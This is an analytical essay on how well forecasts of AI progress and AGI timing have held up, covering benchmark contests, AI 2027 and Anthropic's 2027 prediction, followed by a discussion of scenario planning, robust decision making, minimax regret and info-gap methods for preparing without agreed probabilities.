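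When Craig McKenzie and colleagues compared experts with students, the experts' ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, so they missed about as often. Changing the question seems to help more than expertise does. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people gave wider and better ranges when asked for the low end and the high end separately. An AGI forecaster can do the same by working out what would have to happen for AGI to arrive by the 10% date, and then separately what would have to go wrong for it to take until the 90% date.

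Readers add to the pressure for narrow ranges. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people which was the better estimate of the number of countries in the United Nations, 140 to 150 or 50 to 300. The answer was 159, yet most people preferred the first. The first range also has the better interval score, where lower is better. It scores 100, which is its width of 10 plus 10 times its miss of 9, while the second scores 250, its width. But a forecaster who knows that readers prefer narrow ranges may publish a narrower one than they believe in.

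These studies are a good reason to doubt a three-year interval for a major AI milestone. They are much weaker evidence against a 43-year interval, because a general tendency to give overly narrow ranges doesn't show that every range is too narrow.

### Five years ahead and further

Most forecasting studies cover questions that resolve within a year or two. The main exception is the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over roughly two decades. He found that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

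Tetlock and colleagues later studied forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat non-specialists at judging which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. So some long-range skill exists, at least in subjects that, unlike AI, change little from year to year.

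In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy searched for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more, and concluded that very little could be learned from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to check, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare them with. So nobody knows how often to expect an 80% interval that ends in 2060 to contain the actual outcome. The AI forecasts that have resolved all cover shorter periods.

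### AI scores since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI would have reached on four tests by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the predictions for 2022 with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters had predicted 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far upper tails of the forecasters' distributions. AI also improved somewhat faster than predicted at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat more slowly at resisting images designed to fool it.

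The platform limited how wide a range people could give, which explains part of the failure. Lifland, who took part, thought that if he could have set any range, there was a 40% chance his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result, but a 90% chance the MATH result would still have been above it. Steinhardt had also paid a separate group, Samotsvety, whose members could give any range they liked. The 2022 MATH score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

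The MATH result came from a single model, Minerva, which Google published on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record at closing would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

The second year went better for some. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters' range included the MATH result, but they again missed MMLU badly. Steinhardt's published reasoning about possible sources of improvement on MATH left out two things. He forgot that larger models would also train on more data, which lowered his forecast. He also forgot that the next record-holder might lack an advantage of the previous one, which raised it; the new model had far less specialised training in mathematics.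 The two omissions partly cancelled out. Steinhardt concluded that forecasters should leave room for "other" causes.

The 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction also asked about near-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

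| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. This suggests that they had underestimated progress in AI in particular rather than technological progress in general.

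Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. This is partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Still, departures from a trend based on arguments about what AI lacks have not made forecasts more accurate so far.

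### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

Later forecasters knew about these surprises and could extrapolate from faster trends. Epoch AI scored the forecasts of the 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey about 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from several groups, including the institute's newer expert panel.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
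|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics, end of 2025 (survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests, end of 2025 (survey) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 (survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem (survey) | 2% | 0.6% |
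| 80% time horizon of 3 hours (panel) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

The survey's respondents came close on most of the tests. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, and their forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. As a group, they already expected AGI unusually soon. The AI researchers in the last row expected much slower progress, and their forecast was off by 28 years.

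The panel gave better odds on a similar question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI has now done so, and the Riemann hypothesis is among the problems solved. On that question alone, the panel did fairly well, because it thought the event more likely than not. But it happened surprisingly early. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most, had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

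Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also checked his own ranges. Three have held or are on course to, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and the best score reached 94% that September. He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although on the curve such scores usually follow, it is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%.

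If a forecaster gives two trends equal chances, the midpoint is a reasonable best guess, but the range has to include both. The first mistake is to cover only the middle, which might seem prudent but will miss whichever trend turns out to be right.

Another forecast range came into doubt in 2026. In January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours. METR measured a model released weeks later at about 12 hours, up from 5. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But METR's 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's 60% interval for the end of the year. When measurements are that uncertain, a forecast range can appear to hold or fail by luck.

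### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters have expected progress too soon, as Herbert Simon did with his ten-year deadline for computer chess. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that had settled by September, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and bold claims both get more attention and fail more often, so its 20% success rate doesn't measure the accuracy of forecasters in general.

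In his comparison, Todd judges the leaders of AI companies more favorably, as only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took between 6 and 18 months. But an error of up to a factor of three is small only when the forecast is short, since it could turn four years into twelve.

*AI 2027* is the most closely graded of the fast forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its numbers for 2025 with reality and arrived at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change that takes 12 months in the scenario takes more than 18 in reality. The individual results were mixed:

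- The scenario had a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters scored their own predictions, although they published the spreadsheet. They have since raised the estimate, most recently to between 70% and 90% in August.

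In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings at Anthropic put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. Their own model had not predicted this either. Progress can thus lag a scenario on most measures while running ahead on the one that matters most for what comes next. These comparisons don't test the team's forecast ranges, because a scenario describes a single path rather than a range.

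### Anthropic's early 2027

Anthropic made the boldest prediction that is still open. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made Anthropic's prediction testable. Greenblatt took powerful AI to mean AI that can almost completely automate AI research, remote scientific work in most fields, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Greenblatt gave it a 6% chance of coming true.

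Anthropic never attached a probability to its forecast. Its wording ranged from "we expect" to "could emerge as soon as", and Greenblatt charitably assumed about 50%. Anthropic made few intermediate predictions. One, from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. Greenblatt judged that this had not come true.

Greenblatt therefore worked backwards to find what 2026 would look like if the prediction were on course. In that scenario, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March, nearly 3 times by June and 5 times by September, and would automate their work by December. Greenblatt himself expected AI to make them about 1.8 times as fast by December.

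Estimates since then differ widely depending on who made them. In April, Anthropic's staff reported on average that AI made them 4 times as fast at coding, which is ahead of the June entry. Greenblatt estimated that AI made AI research work as a whole 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had also estimated that engineers working 10 times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by the same 70%. Taken literally, these two 70% estimates would place Anthropic beyond the September entry, but both are rough, and AI may be helping in ways other than engineering.

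Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) shows that Greenblatt also greatly raised his expectations for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expected AI to manage half of such tasks by the end of 2026, even when they would take a person years.

As of early December 2026, the prediction has not yet failed, but it looks unlikely to come true on time. AI has proved unsolved theorems, as the description requires, but it has not yet fully automated research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates that step only as "20XX?". Its co-founder Jack Clark, according to gentic.news, gave about a 30% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, which leaves less than 30% for the first few months of that year. Even Lifland and colleagues, whose dates are among the earliest, say only that a superhuman AI researcher will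 probably arrive at some point in 2027, and Greenblatt takes powerful AI to be more capable than that. The chance that the prediction comes true on time seems somewhat above Greenblatt's 6% and well below 50%.

A missed deadline would be weaker evidence against Anthropic's forecast than it might seem. Suppose someone had equally trusted Anthropic's assumed 50% probability that powerful AI arrives by the deadline and Greenblatt's 6%. Their trust in Anthropic's view should fall from 50% to 35% if the deadline is missed, and rise to 89% if it is met. If powerful AI arrived in 2028, Anthropic would still have been closer than most of the experts who thought its prediction absurd.

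### From test scores to AGI

Most of the errors on AI questions since 2021 ran the same way, towards expecting too little. They are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same few advances raised many of the scores at once. If the errors on four questions have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, their average carries as much information as

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 1.3

independent questions. Twenty such questions would be worth only 1.4. (The correlation is invented.) Todd's many misses may amount to little more than one discovery, that the faster trend of 2024 would last.

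The questions also tend to cover things that people can measure. Test scores and company revenue rose faster than most forecasters expected, but Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, much as he and most others had predicted. A forecaster who underestimated progress on tests might still be right about AGI if tests don't capture the work that remains. The revenue growth is evidence against this, since customers presumably pay for something useful.

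Accuracy on short-range questions has not shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about extinction risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test scores about as well as those who expected them later. Forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when such machines will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

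The record of AGI dates themselves has the opposite bias, because only early dates can have failed so far. A forecast of 2060, for example, cannot yet have been shown wrong. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and for AGI that lack will last until AGI arrives or many deadlines have passed.

Forecasters have good reason to move their whole range upwards for the next set of test scores. For AGI, they have reason to make a smaller change, mainly at the early end of the range. Widening the range equally at both ends would help if it were simply too narrow, but recent errors have not been equal in both directions.

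One of the tournament's questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts' view by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. A no might therefore do little to settle the disagreement.

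## Scenarios and plans that need no agreed probability

Governments and companies have to prepare for AGI even though forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Some planners therefore describe several ways the future could go, without saying how likely each one is, and look for a plan that would turn out tolerably in all of them.

### Stories without weights

A scenario is a consistent account of how events could unfold. *AI 2027* is a single scenario, but planners usually write three or four that differ in whatever they are least sure about. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) reports that when oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s, Shell adapted more quickly because its managers had already worked through a scenario in which that happened. The managers did not need to think a collapse likely to benefit from the exercise.

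The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote scenarios for advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether the United States, China and the European Union have joined a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. These questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. In some, progress stalls, and in others AI improves itself until nobody can keep up.

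The team considered giving each story a likelihood but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it. That is reasonable if readers would otherwise argue about the numbers and ignore everything else. But a government can't afford to prepare fully for ten futures, and it can't work out how to divide its money from the stories alone.

Lempert and colleagues make a similar complaint about scenario planning in general, which they say has no systematic way of comparing plans. They also think any small set of stories is arbitrary and will miss important futures. People prefer plots that depend on one dramatic event to plots in which small changes add up. For AGI, that would make stories about a single system escaping control more appealing than stories in which thousands of companies gradually hand their decisions to AI.

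### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Lempert and colleagues' alternative, robust decision making, is designed for deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how likely events are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. Analysts start with a plan and use a computer to search hundreds or even millions of possible futures for those in which the plan fails.

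Suppose a government plans to train 200 inspectors of AI systems over four years, starting in 2027. Its analysts list five things that could affect the result: the date of AGI, how much warning there is, how many companies can build it, how quickly inspectors leave for better-paid jobs, and the budget. They choose five values for each and test the plan in all 3,125 combinations. In many of the futures where the plan fails, AGI arrives before the training is finished. In others it arrives after 2040, when the budget has shrunk and most of the inspectors have left.

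The analysts then change the plan so that the government trains 50 inspectors in the first year and expands the programme when AI passes an agreed test. They run the new plan through the same 3,125 futures and find that it fails mainly when AGI arrives within a few months of the test. When further changes stop helping, they tell the government which futures the plan still does not cover.

A robust plan does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even when people with different values judge the results. Lempert and colleagues expect such plans to be adaptive, specifying in advance how to respond to new information. They tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the 21st century, and found that every fixed policy they examined did badly in some futures. The most promising plan set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every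 year to meet them, unless the cost rose too high. They then asked a group of RAND colleagues to invent surprises, added these to the model and tested the plan again. The trial shows how the method works, but they acknowledge that the model was too simple to support real policy.

The method also lets planners use rival models without weighting them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to several models of the climate and the economy without giving any of them a probability. People planning for AGI could likewise test a plan against the AI Futures Model, a simple trend and an estimate based on elapsed time.

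Lempert and colleagues do use probabilities late in the analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter. Analysts can then ask how likely a future would have to be for a different plan to be better. People can agree on that threshold even if they disagree about the probability.

### Three plans and two dates

A hypothetical organisation is choosing between a plan for early AGI, a plan for late AGI and a mixed plan. It scores the results on its own scale.

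| Plan | Value if AGI comes by 2030 | Value if later | Regret if by 2030 | Regret if later | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For early AGI | 10 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| For late AGI | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its value and the value of the best plan for that future. If AGI comes by 2030, for example, the mixed plan is worth 7 and the best plan is worth 10, so the mixed plan's regret is 3. Under a rule that Savage discussed, now called minimax regret, the organisation chooses the plan whose largest regret across the futures is smallest, which here is the mixed plan.

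The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a simpler rule, maximin, which recommends the plan whose worst value is highest. It also favours the mixed plan, but *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) warns that it is often too conservative. Suppose the only alternative to the plan for early AGI were doing nothing, which is worth 3 whenever AGI arrives. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst value of the plan for early AGI is 2. The organisation would then give up 7 points if AGI came early in order to gain 1 if it came late. Minimax regret instead favours the plan for early AGI.

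Neither rule uses a probability. To see what one would add, let *p* be the probability that AGI comes by 2030. The average values of the original three plans are then:

- for early AGI, 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*;
- for late AGI, *p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 − 8*p*;
- mixed, 7.

The plan for early AGI beats the mixed plan only if *p* is above 62.5%, and the plan for late AGI beats it only if *p* is below 25%. Two board members who put *p* at 30% and 60% should therefore both choose the mixed plan, even if they think they seriously disagree.

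Sometimes no single plan is best across the whole range of probabilities. Ben's two models gave 10% and 50% for AGI by the end of 2030. The mixed plan is best at 50%, but the plan for late AGI is best at 10%, where it is worth 8.2. Ben can still rule out the plan for early AGI, and he only has to decide whether the probability is above 25%, which is much easier than estimating the probability itself.

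The mixed plan wins so easily because of the values in the table. If splitting the budget left both halves unfinished, the mixed plan might be worth only 5 in either future. Its worst regret would then be 5, the smallest of the three, so it would still be the minimax-regret choice. Yet the organisation could do better on average by tossing a coin to choose between the other two plans, which would give it an average of 5.5 in either future. Whatever probability it assigned to each future, at least one of the specialised plans would have a higher average value than the mixed one.

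Minimax regret can also give too much influence to unlikely futures, one of several faults that Lempert and colleagues note. Suppose someone adds a very sudden arrival of AGI in which the three plans would be worth 100, 1 and 50. The mixed plan's worst regret rises to 50, and the rule now recommends the plan for early AGI, however improbable the sudden arrival is. An organisation that chose by average value, and otherwise gave AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, would switch to that plan only if it gave the sudden arrival a probability above about 3.5%. Once a list contains extreme futures, planners need at least a rough idea of how likely those futures are.

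Planners may not need to agree on a rule if several rules favour the same measures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rates capabilities a government might need in AI emergencies involving loss of control, seizures of power, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most of the rules it tests give nearly the same ranking, with the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries close to the top. A rule that counts only decisive measures puts containing AI systems already in use first and moves mobilising institutions far down. The ranking is weak evidence because the paper rates only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. But a government could use the same method to check whether its disagreements about risk affect what it should do first.

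### How wrong can the forecast be?

A related method keeps the forecast and examines how much error a plan can survive. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, a short account by the method's inventor, Yakov Ben-Haim, covers how wrong the data and models can be before the plan stops giving an adequate result, and whether the plan could exploit a favourable surprise.

Suppose a company's best estimate for AGI is 2033. A plan that would be ready in 2032 allows for an error of one year if AGI comes early, and a plan that would be ready in 2029 allows for an error of four. If both would be good enough, info-gap theory favours the second. The first might be better if AGI came in 2040, because the company would have had longer to improve it. Ben-Haim's second question is meant to reveal advantages of that kind.

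Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, objects that the first question is only a simple case of Wald's maximin and examines only values near the estimate. For example, one plan might work if AGI arrives at any time from 2029 to 2037 and fail otherwise. Another might work at any time from 2027 to 2060 except during 2032, when the company will be replacing its computers. If the estimate is 2033, the first plan still works if the estimate is off by four years, but the second can fail if it is off by one. Info-gap theory therefore ranks the first plan higher, although the second works for far more dates.

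This objection is serious for AGI, because forecasters disagree by decades and have no agreed starting estimate. The method is safer when there is a good estimate and the errors around it are smaller, as with the cost of a data centre that a company is about to build.

### Preparing for early and late AGI

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to pick a single date to plan around. They want governments to treat an early arrival of AGI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that war without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and takes years to prepare for.

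They separate measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, from measures that make sense only for some dates. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense if AGI arrives early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it arrives late. If AGI comes late, a government that prepared early still has its experts and tests. But hasty rules could favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody could measure how many inventions were lost as a result.

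For measures tied to a date, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments revise plans that assume a late arrival if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers are already hard to apply. AI may already complete projects of that length when the results are easy to check, as Greenblatt expected, but this may not hold for projects with vague goals. Outsiders can't measure how much research AI has automated, because most of the evidence is inside the companies.

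Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against automatic trip wires. AI has passed professional examinations and many other supposedly difficult tests, and no single result changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a threshold means as soon as AI reaches it. But if a trigger only starts a discussion, AGI might arrive before the discussion ends. A sensible compromise would be to make cheap and reversible steps, such as hiring more inspectors, automatic and to require discussion only for costly ones.

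Google DeepMind's safety research allows for a similar uncertainty. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up of safety measures that the company could put in place quickly if necessary. They concentrate on measures that fit its current training methods, because other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

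If AGI comes late, DeepMind will have spent less on those guarantees than it could have. The approach also assumes that AI's abilities will not jump suddenly without a matching jump in computing power or research effort. The plan could therefore fail if an unforeseen shortcut caused such a jump, even though its measures are meant to be ready at any time.

In the Forethought essay, Ord applies the same thinking to people who want to help AI turn out well, and warns against two misuses of uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date suits you, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear, by which time only crude responses will be left.

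Ord wants a portfolio of work aimed at different dates. Governments and universities should do more to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, but Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so even if its arrival would make the book useless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Founding a research field or training students can take longer but achieve much more. Plans for a late arrival should also rely less on today's circumstances, since by 2035 other companies may lead AI development and China may make its own advanced chips.

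One reply is that work aimed at an early arrival of AGI has more leverage. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, which Ord accepts as a reason to favour such work. An early arrival may also be more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for because less will have changed. Work done for an early arrival may remain useful if AGI comes late, but a book published too late does not help.

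The strength of this reply depends on the numbers. As an invented example, suppose urgent work is worth 3 if transformative AI comes within five years and 0.25 if it comes later, while slow work is worth nothing in the first case and 1 in the second. At Ord's probability of 20%, both kinds of work have an average value of 0.8. Someone who puts the probability at 50% should value urgent work at about 1.6 and slow work at 0.5. After METR's findings at Anthropic, more people probably hold views like this second one.

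Even they have a reason to want some slow work, because the first few people to take up a neglected project usually achieve more than the next hundred to join a crowded one. A community can also carry out a mixed plan without leaving everything half finished, because some members can write books while others work on next year's models.

### Where the probabilities come back in

A set of scenarios can favor some risks over others even when it assigns no probabilities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism. If planners rank measures by the number of scenarios in which they help, terrorism gets 80% of the weight, although nobody has argued that 80% of emergencies will be terrorist attacks.

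The same thing can happen with AGI. Suppose the organisation in the table writes seven scenarios in which AGI comes by 2030 and three in which it comes later, and takes a simple average of each plan's scores. The plan for early AGI scores 7.6 and the mixed plan scores 7. If someone then splits one of the late scenarios into five versions, there are seven scenarios of each kind. The plan for early AGI falls to 6 and the mixed plan wins, although nobody has learned anything about AGI.

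This kind of double counting doesn't affect minimax regret, since repeating a scenario doesn't change the worst regret. But the result still depends on which scenarios are on the list, as the sudden-arrival scenario showed, and planners have to judge plausibility to make that list. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It left them out because misuse matters more to policy, and says it did not consider them unlikely. A reader who took its scenarios as a balanced picture of what may happen would therefore overestimate the danger of making such models freely available.

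Mengesha and colleagues try to make such choices visible. For each kind of emergency, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. They admit that another team would choose different features. They also see no neutral alternative, since explicit weights would bring back the forecasts they were trying to avoid. But a planner can choose a varied set of scenarios first and then check which probabilities would change the decision.

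A detailed story can also make readers forget that it is one of many. Ord says that many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, though its authors meant it to illustrate something important that could happen. Ord expects some people to dismiss the authors, and others who worry about AI, if 2027 passes quietly. Details make a story easier to believe, but each one lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. To avoid this misunderstanding, scenario writers could publish a second story with a much later date, or put their probability for the milestone on the first page.

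Scenarios also leave out whatever nobody has imagined. The 3,125 futures in the inspectors example differ in only five respects, and running more of them won't reveal a sixth that decides the outcome. Lempert and colleagues hope that a varied enough set will contain a future close to the real one. That may work when an unforeseen cause has a familiar effect. For the inspectors, AGI arriving in 2028 through an unknown training method is much like AGI arriving early for any other reason.

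It works less well when the surprise changes what people need to do. Mengesha and colleagues recall that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. When COVID-19 came, the country's preparations had not allowed for people without symptoms passing it on. For AI emergencies, they suggest asking who would notice the problem, which agency would take charge and whether it would have the legal power to shut a system down. A government with good answers is better prepared for an emergency that nobody listed, though it may still need a power that it did not think to request.
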